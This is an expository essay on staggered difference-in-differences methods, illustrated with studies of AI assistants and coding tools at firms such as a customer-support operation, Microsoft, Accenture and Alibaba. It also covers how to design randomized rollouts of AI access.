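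Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 staggered regressions from 116 economics papers. Switching from TWFE to imputation changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% of comparisons and raised standard errors by 9% on average. Switching to group-time averaging changed the sign in 14.9% and raised standard errors by 40% on average. In the typical regression, negative weights made up only 1.4% of the total absolute weight. After accounting for noise, Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant TWFE estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7% or 2.4%, depending on the estimator. The failures described in the previous section therefore do occur in published economics, but they are usually mild.

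Published estimates in business research appear to hold up less well. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same protocol to 355 regressions from 40 papers in management and marketing journals. The sign changed in 18.0% of comparisons with imputation and 25.1% with group-time averaging, and standard errors rose by 30% and 61%, respectively. Each comparison includes only about 30 papers, so a single paper can move these figures a lot. The disagreement was concentrated in data sets that units enter and leave and in designs where every unit eventually gets the treatment, both of which are common in software releases. Hull likewise found that sign changes with imputation were about 2 percentage points less common for each additional 10% of units that never got the treatment. Neither reanalysis can show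 which estimate is correct, since the estimators may also disagree because parallel trends fail.

### Covariates, interruptions and doses

All of this assumes that the cohorts would have followed parallel trends without adjusting for differences between their workers. Often that is plausible only among similar workers. In the earlier example, where the early office was full of trainees, parallel trends fail for the offices as a whole but may hold between trainees in the two offices. Callaway and Sant'Anna handle this by reweighting the controls. They estimate $p_g(X)$, the probability that a unit with characteristics $X$ belongs to cohort $g$ instead of the holdout, and weight each control unit by $p_g(X)/(1-p_g(X))$. If 80% of trainees and 20% of experienced workers are in the cohort, these weights are 4 and 0.25, so each trainee in the holdout counts 16 times as much as each experienced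 worker. The method fails if every trainee got access, because the holdout then has no trainees to reweight, so a company that wants to measure the effect on trainees has to keep some of them in the holdout.

Controlling for characteristics that change over time is harder. An assistant that answers the easy requests leaves the difficult ones to the workers, so controlling for the difficulty of their requests removes part of the assistant's effect. Even when access doesn't affect the characteristic, the researcher must choose whether to assume parallel trends conditional on its values in every period or only on its values at the start and end of the comparison. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Treatment Effects in Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2026) offers estimators for the every-period version and advises choosing the more plausible assumption, because the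 data can't test one against the other.

Access can also stop, for example when a firm cancels its subscription. The *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025), which accompanies the practitioner's guide, defines a separate effect for each history of access instead of each start date. Over twelve months, if no firm has access in the first month, there are 2,048 possible histories, and most of them would contain few firms or none. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's 2020 estimator $DID_M$ avoids this problem by assuming no carryover, which means that past access has no effect on today's outcome. Their later method drops that assumption and groups units by the date of their first change in access, but its result is harder to interpret.

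A different problem arises when some firms buy 10 seats for an AI tool, some buy 100 and some buy none. Comparing the 100-seat firms with those that bought none works as it does when firms either have access or don't. But concluding that the extra 90 seats caused the difference between the 100-seat and 10-seat firms requires a stronger assumption. We have to assume that if the 10-seat firms had bought 100 seats, their outcomes would have changed as the 100-seat firms' outcomes did. This is often false, because a firm that expects to gain little from AI will probably buy few seats.

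### An AI assistant in customer support

The best-known application of these estimators to AI is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond 2025), which covers 5,172 customer support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small US businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to documentation, and workers could ignore it.

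The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Workers got access after a three-hour online training session. Only two trainers ran these sessions, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of users. Managers chose who attended and when, and they sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. As a result, teammates got access at different times. In the average team, 5% of workers had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. During the study, 1,636 workers used the assistant, and those who never got access provided a large control group.

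Access raised the number of requests resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no measurable gain and small declines in quality. Workers in their first month gained most, and those with more than a year's experience didn't gain. In an event study with the Sun–Abraham estimator, the effect jumps in the first month, rises slightly in the second, and is stable afterwards. When the assistant went down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before access. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they are evidence against assuming that the effect ends when access does.

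The 15% comes from a TWFE regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report results from the four newer estimators, which they describe as similar. The percentages below are relative to the pre-access average of 1.97 requests per hour.

| Method | Extra requests per hour | 95% confidence interval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchers | 0.219 | 0.137 to 0.302 | 11% |
| TWFE | 0.296 | 0.233 to 0.360 | 15% |
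| Group-time effects | 0.489 | 0.374 to 0.605 | 25% |
| Interaction-weighted event study | 0.521 | 0.337 to 0.705 | 26% |
| Imputation | 0.576 | 0.438 to 0.714 | 29% |

All the estimates are positive, and no interval includes zero. But the largest estimate is more than twice the smallest, and the intervals for group-time effects and imputation lie entirely above the one for TWFE, so it is generous to call the estimates "similar."

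The estimate for switchers is probably low because the original version of that estimator covers only the first month of access. The gap between TWFE and the other three more likely comes from the workers hired into vacated slots than from steady growth in the effect, since the event study is nearly flat after the second month. These workers had the assistant from their first day, so they have no baseline and the newer estimators can't measure an effect for them. In the TWFE regression, they help to determine how much workers normally improve with each month on the job. They improved unusually fast, reaching 2.5 requests per hour after two months, while workers without the assistant needed eight to ten. TWFE may therefore attribute part of the assistant's effect to ordinary experience. If that is right, 15% is too low as an average over all months with access, and 25–29% is closer.

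None of the estimators corrects for managers choosing which workers got access and when. Workers who later got access were already resolving 2.0 requests per hour, against 1.7 for those who never did, and they may have been improving at a different speed. As a check, the researchers predicted each worker's start date from the first start date in the same company, office and team, which leaves out managers' decisions about individual team members. Using only the predicted dates, the estimate rose to 0.55. The company had also run a pilot in August 2020 that randomly assigned about half of some 50 workers to the assistant. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 workers who got access with everyone still waiting, and found a gain of 0.20 requests per hour. The data don't cover wages or how many people the company later hired.

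## What the new estimators cannot repair

The estimators in the previous section use better comparison units and weights than TWFE does, but they still need parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillovers. In the two-office example, which has one start date and one comparison office, they all return 7, whether the true effect is 4, 5 or 10.

### Units that were already changing

Workers who choose when to start using an AI tool often have a reason for the timing. A developer who moves to a new project in May may install a coding assistant that week, and would have shipped more code in June even without it. Colleagues who haven't started using the assistant are a poor comparison, because most of them haven't changed projects.

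When managers decide which teams get the assistant first, the bias depends on how they choose. Choosing teams that are always strong causes no bias, because the estimators subtract constant differences between teams, but choosing teams that just had a bad month does. Suppose all teams usually resolve 50 requests per worker per week, and in April a manager gives a useless assistant to the teams that did worst in March, which averaged 44. If those teams were merely unlucky, they would return to 50 anyway, so an estimator with a March baseline would show a gain of 6, while imputation with a twelve-month baseline would show a gain of only 0.5. But if they had been losing 1 request a month all year and kept doing so, the March baseline would show a loss of 1 and the twelve-month baseline a loss of 6.5. The researcher can't rely on either baseline without knowing why the teams were struggling.

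Researchers often respond by matching teams on past output. Roth and colleagues explain that this makes sense if managers gave access based on last month's output, so that access was close to random among teams with the same output. Otherwise, matching can create bias. If an early office averages 50 and a late office averages 40, the researcher has to match the early office with late-office workers who happened to do well in March. Their output falls back in April, so the early office appears to gain.

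### A hiring freeze before the tool arrives

The employer in the earlier example signs a contract in January, stops replacing leavers in February and gets the assistant in April. If it starts with 100 support workers and loses two a month from February, it has 84 by September, while a similar company without a contract stays at 100. A January baseline gives the true effect of the decision to buy, a loss of 16 workers, while a March baseline gives a loss of only 12.

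Now suppose that the company lost a large customer in February and would have shrunk just as fast without AI. The monthly headcounts and the event-study plot are the same as before, but the true effect is 0. The researcher should count the early losses as part of the effect in the first case and attribute none of the decline to AI in the second. Payroll data alone can't distinguish the two cases, though the date of the contract and the reasons for the freeze might.

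### Levels, logs and zeros

Parallel trends also depends on the scale of the outcome. In the two-office example, the effect is 7 requests if the early office would have gained 5 without the assistant, as the late office did. But the late office's rise from 40 to 45 is also a 12.5% gain. If the early office would have gained 12.5% too, it would have reached 56.25, and the effect is 5.75. The first calculation assumes parallel trends in levels and the second assumes them in logs, and at most one of these assumptions can hold here.

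The choice between levels and logs can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose senior developers with an AI tool go from 50 code changes a month to 57, while juniors without it go from 20 to 25. The estimated effect is a gain of 2 changes a month in levels but a 9% loss in logs, because the seniors would have reached 62.5 had they grown by 25% like the juniors. According to Roth and colleagues, parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if access is as good as random in one part of the population and, in the rest, outcomes without access have the same distribution in both periods. Randomized start dates meet that condition. Without them, researchers have to justify their choice of scale. For headcount at firms of very different sizes, I expect equal proportional growth to be the more plausible assumption.

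Logs are also undefined at zero, which is a common value in monthly data on hiring or code. Dropping the zero months discards any worker whom the tool moved from no output to some. Adding 1 before taking the log keeps those workers, but makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. A bonus that goes from nothing to $100 counts as a rise of 4.6 if the researcher records it in dollars and 9.2 in cents, while a bonus that doubles from $1,000 counts as about 0.69 either way. Poisson regression, which models proportional changes in the average, keeps the zeros, and its estimates don't depend on the unit. It assumes parallel trends in ratios, and with one constant for each unit and each period it still uses already-treated units as controls.

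### Why a flat pre-trend is weak reassurance

The usual check of whether the groups moved together before access cannot detect a disturbance that arrives with the tool. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which boys' and girls' heights grow in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, although bar mitzvahs do not cause the divergence. Similarly, a team that gets an AI tool along with a new manager may have a flat pre-trend even if the manager causes part of the later change.

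The test can also miss an existing trend. Suppose the early office gains 2 requests a month on the late office and the assistant has no effect. The difference between the offices then changes by the same amount from February to March as from March to April, with about the same noise. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the first change, the researcher has a 50% chance of finding a significant "effect" in the second, ten times the 5% that a 95% confidence interval should allow.

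Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined how much bias pre-trend tests can miss in published work. Of 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals, 12 were suitable for simulation. For each, Roth simulated a steadily widening gap between the groups, just steep enough for the usual test to catch half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. Larger samples help less than one might hope. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that the test missed a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 37% of runs, though that drift adds up to half a standard deviation over ten periods.

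Passing the test can make the bias worse. In the example, suppose the early office fell 2 requests below its trend in March. February to March then looks flat, so the test passes, but the rise from March to April is 4 instead of 2. Researchers who proceed only when the plot is flat are selecting cases like this one. In Roth's simulations, this selection added as much as 103% to the bias in the first period after treatment and 48% to the bias in the average effect. Borusyak and colleagues offer a test that uses only observations without access, and they prove that passing it doesn't distort the estimates if errors are uncorrelated and equally variable. Their test can still miss trends, especially if it covers too many periods.

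### How large a violation would overturn the result

A more useful question is how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a way to answer it. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which the gap between the two groups would have changed from period $t-1$ to period $t$ without access, and let $g$ be the period in which access starts. Under no anticipation, the data reveal $\delta_t$ before $g$ but not afterwards. The researcher assumes that

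$$|\delta_t| \le \bar M \cdot \max_{s<g} |\delta_s| \quad \text{for every } t \ge g,$$

which means that no later disturbance is more than $\bar M$ times as large as the worst earlier one. Setting $\bar M = 0$ gives back exact parallel trends. The largest $\bar M$ at which the result survives is its breakdown value.

Suppose that before April the gap between the two offices never changed by more than 1 request from one month to the next, and that the estimated effect is 3 in April and 7 in September. Ignoring sampling noise, the true April effect is between 2 and 4 if $\bar M = 1$, and the breakdown value is 3. September is six monthly changes after March, so with $\bar M = 1$ the bias could have reached 6, and the true effect is between 1 and 13. The breakdown value is only 7/6. The September estimate is more than twice as large as the April one but much less robust. *An Honest Approach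 to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth 2019), an earlier version of their paper, found this pattern in a study of a French tax cut for restaurants, where the first-year rise in profits was much more robust than the effect four years on.

If the early office was already gaining steadily on the late one, the researcher can instead extend that trend and let its slope change by at most $M$ each period. A prior gain of 1 request a month would account for 6 of the 7 requests by September. Letting the slope change by 0.05 requests every month would be enough to account for the remaining request, since the deviations from the trend add up to $21M$, or 1.05 requests, over six months.

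Calculations on real data also account for noise in the estimates. In the worked example for HonestDiD, the software that implements the method, the first-year effect of US states' Medicaid expansions on insurance coverage is still significant at $\bar M = 1.5$ but just loses significance at 2. AI studies may be less robust. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which studies Google and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for comments per day and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. Allowing for a disturbance half as large as the worst one before treatment would therefore make the effect on comments indistinguishable from zero.

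A high breakdown value isn't proof either. If the months before access were unusually quiet, even twice the worst earlier disturbance is small, and a mandate or reorganisation that arrives with the tool could easily exceed it. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method with weights that set how much each earlier period counts, but they can't help if every earlier period was quiet.

### Developers who chose their own start dates

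In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests (accepted code changes) within a year. A study by He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The mandate reached everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. The study instead estimates what happened after each developer's first logged use of one of two AI coding tools.

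| Method | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| One constant per developer, one before-and-after term for the mandate | 42% |
| TWFE | 22% |
| Group-time effects | 18% (not significant) |
| Imputation | 14% (significant only at the 10% level) |

He and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to calendar time. They may be right, but by then almost everyone had started, and the few remaining developers are a weak basis for estimating what the rest would have done without AI. Some of them had also used AI, since 36 of the 113 developers whom the study counts as never adopting had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Counting those 36 as adopters, and moving some start dates earlier, raises the 42% estimate to 51%.

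All four estimates assume that nothing else changed for developers in the month they started. He et al. checked for extra effort and found that developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a third of the initial jump. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. A Poisson model that keeps months without output gives an estimate of 27%, so the result doesn't depend on leaving those months out. Before adoption, the imputation estimates stay between −0.02 and +0.06 on the log scale, and none is significant.

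That flat average hides large swings before adoption among the heaviest users. The quarter of adopters who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But the heavy users' estimates before adoption range from −0.7 to +0.6, swings about half the size of their later gain, and a joint test firmly rejects a flat pre-trend. He and his colleagues note that the swings don't rise towards the start date, and they treat the results by level of use as descriptive. The study is good evidence that output rises when developers start using AI, but much weaker evidence about how much of the rise the tools cause.

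### Branches that read a memo differently

More credible variation in timing comes from a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Few used it, so from April the company required 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened after headquarters sent a memo in July cutting the target to 100. Some branches took the memo as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen of the 42 branches adopted the lower target at once, eight did so later in the year, and 15 kept enforcing 200 through December. Everyone had access to the assistant throughout, so the study measures the effect of easing the pressure to use AI, not the effect of the AI itself.

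Lowering the target cut monthly queries by 29 per employee, or 30%. About 90% of the decline came from repeated or off-task queries, and the change in work-related queries was small and not statistically significant. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff. The interaction-weighted estimator gives similar results. A Poisson model also gives a 30% fall in queries, so it matters little whether the effect is estimated in numbers of queries or in percentages.

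The design assumes that branches whose local HR office acted on the memo would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Headquarters hadn't looked at usage data before it lowered the target, and employees didn't choose their branch's date, which removes the main worry about the software company. Gong and colleagues also found that branch characteristics don't significantly predict the switching date (p = 0.67), but with only 42 branches the test can miss substantial differences. Before July, branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per employee a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did, and 51% of their staff were active users, compared with 39%. The pre-trend check is also short, because the data start in March and most switching branches have only four months before the change. During those months, the share of staff who had ever tried the assistant rose from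 15% to 59%.

These weaknesses matter little for the query counts. Employees clustered around 200 queries until their own branch switched and around 100 afterwards, which is hard to explain except by the target. The timing also suggests that news from other branches didn't change behaviour early. The sales result is less certain, because an HR office that quickly eases one burden on staff may ease others in the same month. It also comes from only eight branches. Dropping any one of them barely changes the estimate, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 14%.

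## Randomizing the date of access

The Chinese branches made a good comparison because their switching dates depended on how an HR office read a memo, not on how the staff were doing. A company can create a similar comparison deliberately by listing its units, deciding how many will start in each period, and drawing the names by lot. Evaluators then don't need a separate argument that the early units would have changed like the late ones without AI, because the order was random.

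### Treating the draw as the only source of chance

Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, build their statistics on the lottery itself. In their framework each unit has a fixed outcome for every possible start date, and chance enters only through the date that the unit draws. If $N_a$ of the $N$ units start on date $a$, every possible assignment has the same probability:

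$$\Pr(\text{assignment}) = \frac{\prod_a N_a!}{N!}$$

Researchers call this design-based inference. It suits a company that has data on its whole staff, because those workers aren't clearly a sample of any larger population.

Suppose six teams take part, and a random draw gives three of them access to the assistant in April while the other three wait. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 possible draws, all equally likely. In September the early teams resolve 57, 58 and 61 requests per worker, and the late teams resolve 49, 50 and 52. If the assistant had no effect on any team, these six numbers would have been the same whatever the draw, and the three best teams would have been in the early group with probability 1/20. This calculation needs no assumption about trends or the distribution of the noise.

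Athey and Imbens distinguish assumptions that the design can guarantee from those it can't. A company can guarantee random dates by running the lottery properly, but a team that drew October might still put off its tedious work until then.

Athey and Imbens also prove that when access dates are random, the TWFE regression gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of causal effects, though the weights have the same problems as before. The usual standard errors are conservative, meaning that they tend to be too large.

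### Why subtracting the whole baseline can waste precision

With random dates, DiD is valid but often needlessly noisy. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, start from two periods and a family of estimators that subtract some multiple $\beta$ of the gap that existed before access:

$$\hat\theta_\beta = (\bar Y_{\text{early},2} - \bar Y_{\text{late},2}) - \beta\,(\bar Y_{\text{early},1} - \bar Y_{\text{late},1})$$

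DiD sets $\beta = 1$, and a plain comparison after access sets $\beta = 0$. Under a lottery, the gap before access averages zero over all possible draws, so every value of $\beta$ gives an unbiased estimate and the choice affects only the variance. If output is equally variable in both periods and has correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance is proportional to $1 + \beta^2 - 2\beta\rho$, which is smallest at $\beta = \rho$.

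Suppose the teams that drew April averaged 51 requests in March, against 49 for the rest, and 58 against 50 in September. DiD subtracts the whole March gap and gives 8 − 2 = 6. But if the correlation between a team's March and September requests is 0.3, most of that gap was chance and would have faded anyway, so the best estimate subtracts only 0.3 of it ($\beta = 0.3$) and gives 8 − 0.6 = 7.4. At that correlation, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1.4 for DiD, 1.0 if March is ignored, and 0.91 with the best $\beta$. DiD is more precise than the plain September comparison only when the correlation is above one half.

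Roth and Sant'Anna extend this to many cohorts. Their estimator adjusts for all the chance differences between cohorts before access and estimates the best weights from the data. They applied it to a randomized rollout of training for Chicago police officers. The original analysis reported large falls in complaints and use of force, partly because of a statistical error. After the correction, group-time averaging gave wide confidence intervals. The new estimator's standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller, and they could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13%, while the earlier analysis could rule out only falls of more than 33%.

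The gain depends on the dates being random, or close to it. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that random timing is sometimes believable among units that all eventually get the treatment, even if the units that never get it are quite different. In that case, researchers may do better to drop the never-treated units than to assume that they follow the same trend.

### Stepped-wedge trials and the calendar

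Medical researchers have long randomized timing in stepped-wedge trials, in which every clinic or ward eventually gets the treatment and a lottery decides when. The design appeals to hospitals that wouldn't accept being a permanent control group. Its weakness is that more sites have the treatment as time passes, so the treatment's effect can be confused with other changes over the same period.

Suppose four clinics introduce a new booking system in random order, one a month from month 2 to month 5. The system has no effect, but each clinic's daily number of patients rises by one every month as winter approaches. Over months 1 to 5, clinics average 2 more patients a day in the months with the system than in the months without it, because the months with the system are on average two months later. Randomizing the order doesn't remove this bias, because more clinics have the system in later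 months.

The remedy is to compare clinics only within the same month, but every clinic has the system by month 5, so no comparison group remains from then on. *Optimal study designs for cluster randomised trials* reports the design for ten clusters over six periods that performs best on average across 18 assumptions about how outcomes are correlated. It puts six clusters into an ordinary parallel trial and staggers the other four. An AI rollout can apply the same idea by keeping a holdout, a group that doesn't get access during the study.

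### How many units should start in each period

A company that can choose the size of its waves can choose them for precision. Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, solve this problem. When the effect arrives in full in the first period and then stays constant, the 2019 version of *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* gives a simple rule for the share of units that should have access in period $t$ of $T$:

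$$\omega_t = \frac{2t-1}{2T}$$

Over four periods, the shares of workers with access are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. With 800 workers, 100 get access in period 1, 200 more get it in each of the next three periods, and 100 never get it.

The TWFE regression offers a way to check the rule. The variance of its estimate is inversely proportional to the sum of the squared "unpredicted parts" of access, which per unit is

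$$P = \sum_t \frac{2t-1-T}{T}\,\omega_t - \sum_t \omega_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_t \omega_t\Big)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $\omega_t = \frac{2t-1}{2T} + (\bar\omega - \frac{1}{2})$, where $\bar\omega$ is the average share over all periods. When $\bar\omega = 1/2$, this reduces to the rule $\omega_t = \frac{2t-1}{2T}$, and $P$ is 0.3125 for four periods. If half the workers instead get access on a single date halfway through, $P$ is 0.25, so that design needs 25% more workers for the same precision.

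But $\bar\omega$ doesn't have to be 1/2. Shares of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 also give 0.3125, because workers who always have access and workers who never do both show no change in access, so they count the same in the regression. The schedule that begins at zero is clearly better for an AI product, because the 100 workers who would have had access from the first day, and so no baseline, join the holdout instead, which grows to 200.

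If the effect takes several periods to build up, the shares should no longer rise in a straight line. Xiong and colleagues find that few units should start at first, then many, then few again. For example, a rollout might have eight periods and an effect that builds up in three steps over a worker's first three periods of access. The shares that maximize the sum of $P$ over the three steps, using outcomes from period 3 on, are then roughly 0, 9, 25, 42, 58, 75, 91 and 100%. Few workers should start near the end because those who start in the last period show only the first step.

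That schedule ends with everyone on the product, which is fine only if the effect stops growing after three periods. A company that doubts this should keep a holdout and accept slightly less precision under the model. Xiong and colleagues also propose an adaptive version, in which the experimenter uses the data from each period to decide whether to continue and how many units to add. In realistic settings, their designs cut the opportunity cost of experimenting by more than half compared with fixed designs.

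### Drawing within groups, and drawing teams

A lottery balances the cohorts on average, but any single draw can be uneven. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three randomized rollouts of GitHub Copilot. At the consulting firm Accenture, the developers chosen for access were already saving 3.6 code changes a week, compared with 2.6 in the control group. At Microsoft, 61% of those chosen were junior, compared with 55% of the rest.

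Stratifying prevents most of these accidents. The company sorts its workers into small groups with similar roles, seniority and past output, then randomizes access dates separately within each group. Groups of four suit the schedule of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, because one member can start in each of periods 2, 3 and 4 and one can stay in the holdout.

Whether to randomize by worker or by team depends on how much colleagues affect each other. If developers reuse code that their teammates wrote with AI, it's better to give whole teams the same date. This makes the estimates less precise, because teammates' outcomes are correlated. With teams of size $m$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance rises by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. Microsoft randomized 616 developers individually and 1,130 by team, with an average of 6.2 people per team. If the correlation were 0.1, the factor would be 1.52, and the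 1,130 would provide about as much information as 740 developers randomized individually.

Workers can also be linked through shared customers. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered study of a large technology firm that randomized AI tools among its sales and support staff for several quarters in 2024 and 2025. The firm assigned all the employees a given customer spoke to to the same group, so the researchers can test whether customers did better as well as whether staff sold more. The study has no published results yet.

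### Copilot licences at 66 firms

The broadest randomized rollout of an AI tool at work came about because licences were scarce. When Microsoft released Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model into its email, meeting and document software, each firm could buy only 300 licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 large firms that agreed to assign at least 50 of those licences at random among at least twice as many workers. Half of the 7,137 workers in the sample got a licence. Firms joined at different times between September 2023 and October 2024 and kept to the random assignment for six months.

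The rollout was staggered across firms, but the analysis does not use already-treated workers as controls for newly treated ones. Every worker with a licence has controls at the same firm in the same month, and the regression has a separate constant for each firm in each month since the firm joined.

On average, workers with a licence used Copilot in 41% of the weeks, and 10% never used it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than how the worker had previously spent time. Workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the experiment, and the offer of a licence cut that by 1.3 hours. For those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had a licence, Dillon and colleagues estimate a cut of 3.6 hours, or 31%.

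The larger number, 3.6 hours, is the effect of the offer divided by the increase in regular use that the offer caused, about 36 percentage points. This calculation attributes the whole effect to regular users. But someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time on email too, in which case 3.6 hours is too high.

Time in meetings and the number of documents that people finished didn't change. Dillon and colleagues think that workers changed what they could change alone, and that shorter meetings would need colleagues to agree. The design can't test this well, because only about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had a licence, and the average was 37% even in the more saturated half of the sample. A lottery that spreads licences thinly can measure individual habits well, but it is poorly suited to measuring reorganisation. The data also don't cover the quality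 of the work.

### Three coding experiments and the cost of weak take-up

Cui and colleagues' three experiments all ended with everyone getting Copilot, after very different waits.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Who drew lots | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams |
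| Longest wait for access | About seven months | Five months | Six weeks |
| Effect of use on completed pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |

The manufacturer ran a true staggered rollout, sending invitations every week in random order. Cui and colleagues explain that it did so because the coordinators couldn't persuade managers to accept a long delay. This experiment has the largest sample and by far the noisiest estimate. Six weeks is a short time to detect a difference in a quantity that is zero in two-thirds of developer-weeks.

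Microsoft's experiment suffered from low take-up. The company emailed the people randomly chosen for early access to Copilot, and 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company opened Copilot to the control group, whose members had started asking for it. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised completed pull requests by an estimated 3.9% (standard error 3.8). Dividing by the average difference in use between the two groups, about 18 percentage points, gives an effect on users of 22% (standard error 22).

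The effect of offering a product shrinks in proportion to take-up while the noise stays the same, so the sample needed to estimate the effect on users with a given precision grows with one over the square of take-up. At 18% take-up, the required sample is about 32 times as large as it would be if everyone offered the product used it. Accenture trained its developers and asked managers to encourage them to use the product. The average difference in use was about 50 percentage points, so the required sample was only 4 times as large, but the experiment had just 320 developers.

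Cui and colleagues recover some precision by giving more weight to weeks when Copilot use differed most between the two groups, and by including weeks after the control group got access, when use still differed. This cuts the standard error at Microsoft from 22 to 12.9. If Copilot improved over the period, the weighting also shifts the estimate towards the versions in use during the most heavily weighted weeks.

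Pooling the three experiments gives a 26% increase in completed pull requests among users, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. This estimate excludes an earlier trial that Accenture abandoned after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. The incomplete data from that trial give an estimate of −39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the pooled figure to 21%.

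Ordinary DiD on the same data, using the dates on which developers chose to start, gives 6% overall, with a standard error of only 1.7. The DiD estimate is lower than the experimental one at Microsoft and the manufacturer, and much higher at Accenture (53% against 18%). The experiments are too noisy to show how wrong DiD was, but there's no sign of a consistent bias that a researcher could correct for.

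### Customer service at Alibaba

Alibaba's experiment was shorter and far more precise. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 5,940 customer service workers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them saw AI suggestions about what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it, or ignore it.

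Take-up was no higher than in the coding trials. Workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and 18% of workers with access never used one. But the data include the length of each of 2.56 million chats, so even small effects of access on chat length are detectable.

| | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
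| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation for most workers, who used the suggestions in far fewer than all of their chats. Ratings rose most among the workers who had been rated lowest. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem, apparently because these workers spent more time away in other chats when they used the tool. The earlier study of customer support at an American software firm also found small declines in quality among the best workers. In the newer study a lottery decided when workers got access, so the declines can't be explained by managers giving the best workers access at a bad moment.

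Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the experiment ended. Use was still rising in the fourth week, so the experiment measured only the start of the learning curve.

### A lottery inside OpenAI's programme for academics

OpenAI is running a phased release that would suit this kind of design. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, the company is giving 100,000 researchers in mathematics and the sciences a year of access to its most advanced models, roughly equivalent to its $200-a-month plan. Each can invite four collaborators from the same institution. The first 10,000 places, from summer 2026, go to researchers at institutions that include the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure, and the rollout continues through 2027. OpenAI selects the recipients, and Axios mentions no lottery and no rule for ordering the other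 90,000.

A comparison between the first 10,000 and everyone else would therefore be weak. Mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study have few teaching duties and unusual collaborators, so there is no reason to expect their output to follow the same path as a typical university department's.

OpenAI could keep its priorities and still measure the effect. It could split the remaining 90,000 places into three waves of 30,000, starting in January, March and May 2027, and choose which institutions belong to each wave. Within each wave, it would draw lots to decide which half of the institutions start at once and which half start six months later. The lottery has to be between institutions because, if it were between individuals, a researcher who drew an early date could invite a colleague who drew a late one.

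| Months since the wave began | Early half | Late half | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Has access | Waiting | Effect of up to six months of access |
| 7–12 | Has access | Has access | Effect of a six-month head start |
| 13–18 | Access has ended | Has access | Current access against past access |

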